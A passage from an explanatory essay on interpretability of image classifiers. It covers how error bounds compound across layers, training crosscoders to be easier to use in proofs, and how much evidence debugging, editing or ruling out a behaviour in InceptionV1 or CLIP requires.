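error after layer n  ≤  K × (error after layer n − 1)  +  new error in layer n
```

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K were 3 in each of InceptionV1's nine modules, and each module added an error of 0.1, the limit on the total error after the last module would be about 984, which is too loose to guarantee any label.

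The researchers tested the idea on small language models and obtained meaningful bounds for single MLP layers but not for a whole model. They traced part of the error to features that interact in the same neuron, and trained crosscoders with a penalty on these interactions. With the penalty, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without it. So researchers can train explanations to be easier to use in proofs, though a stronger penalty made the full reconstruction worse.

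It is also harder to specify what to prove about images. The largest of four numbers has an exact definition, but nobody can define "all photographs of huskies" mathematically. A proof could cover the 50,000 validation images, but running InceptionV1 on them already gives its exact accuracy. A proof about accuracy would also have to be extremely tight to exclude a rule that rarely applies. The 95.3% guarantee for the number task allows the network to be wrong on nearly 800,000 inputs. Gross and colleagues' method can in principle bound other quantities, so a proof could address the unwanted behaviour directly if someone could define it.

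### Debugging, editing and ruling out

Debugging requires the least evidence. If a classifier calls a freight car a fence, and a researcher suspects graffiti because of the circuit, they can ablate the graffiti feature and see whether the label changes. If the suspicion is wrong, the researcher loses some time. An average faithfulness score is good enough for choosing which circuits to try, and a stable circuit is less likely to be an artifact of the example photographs.

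To predict what an edit will do, researchers need to test it on images that differ from those used to find the circuit, including images on which the edit should change nothing. When Żukowska and colleagues weakened CLIP's response to misleading words, they measured both the model's response to these attacks and its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Those results support using the edit on similar images, but they offer much less support if someone is looking for a way around it. In that case, researchers should also search for the inputs on which the edit does worst, and on a very small network they could certify the edit against slight changes to particular images.

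Ruling out a behaviour requires a claim about every input that matters. If a researcher tested 30,000 random photographs and found no unexplained "toaster" labels, they could say with 95% confidence that the yellow-square rule affects fewer than one in 10,000 photographs of that kind. To say that InceptionV1 has no such rule, they would have to explain all the weights that could implement it, or prove that the unexplained ones are too weak to change a label.
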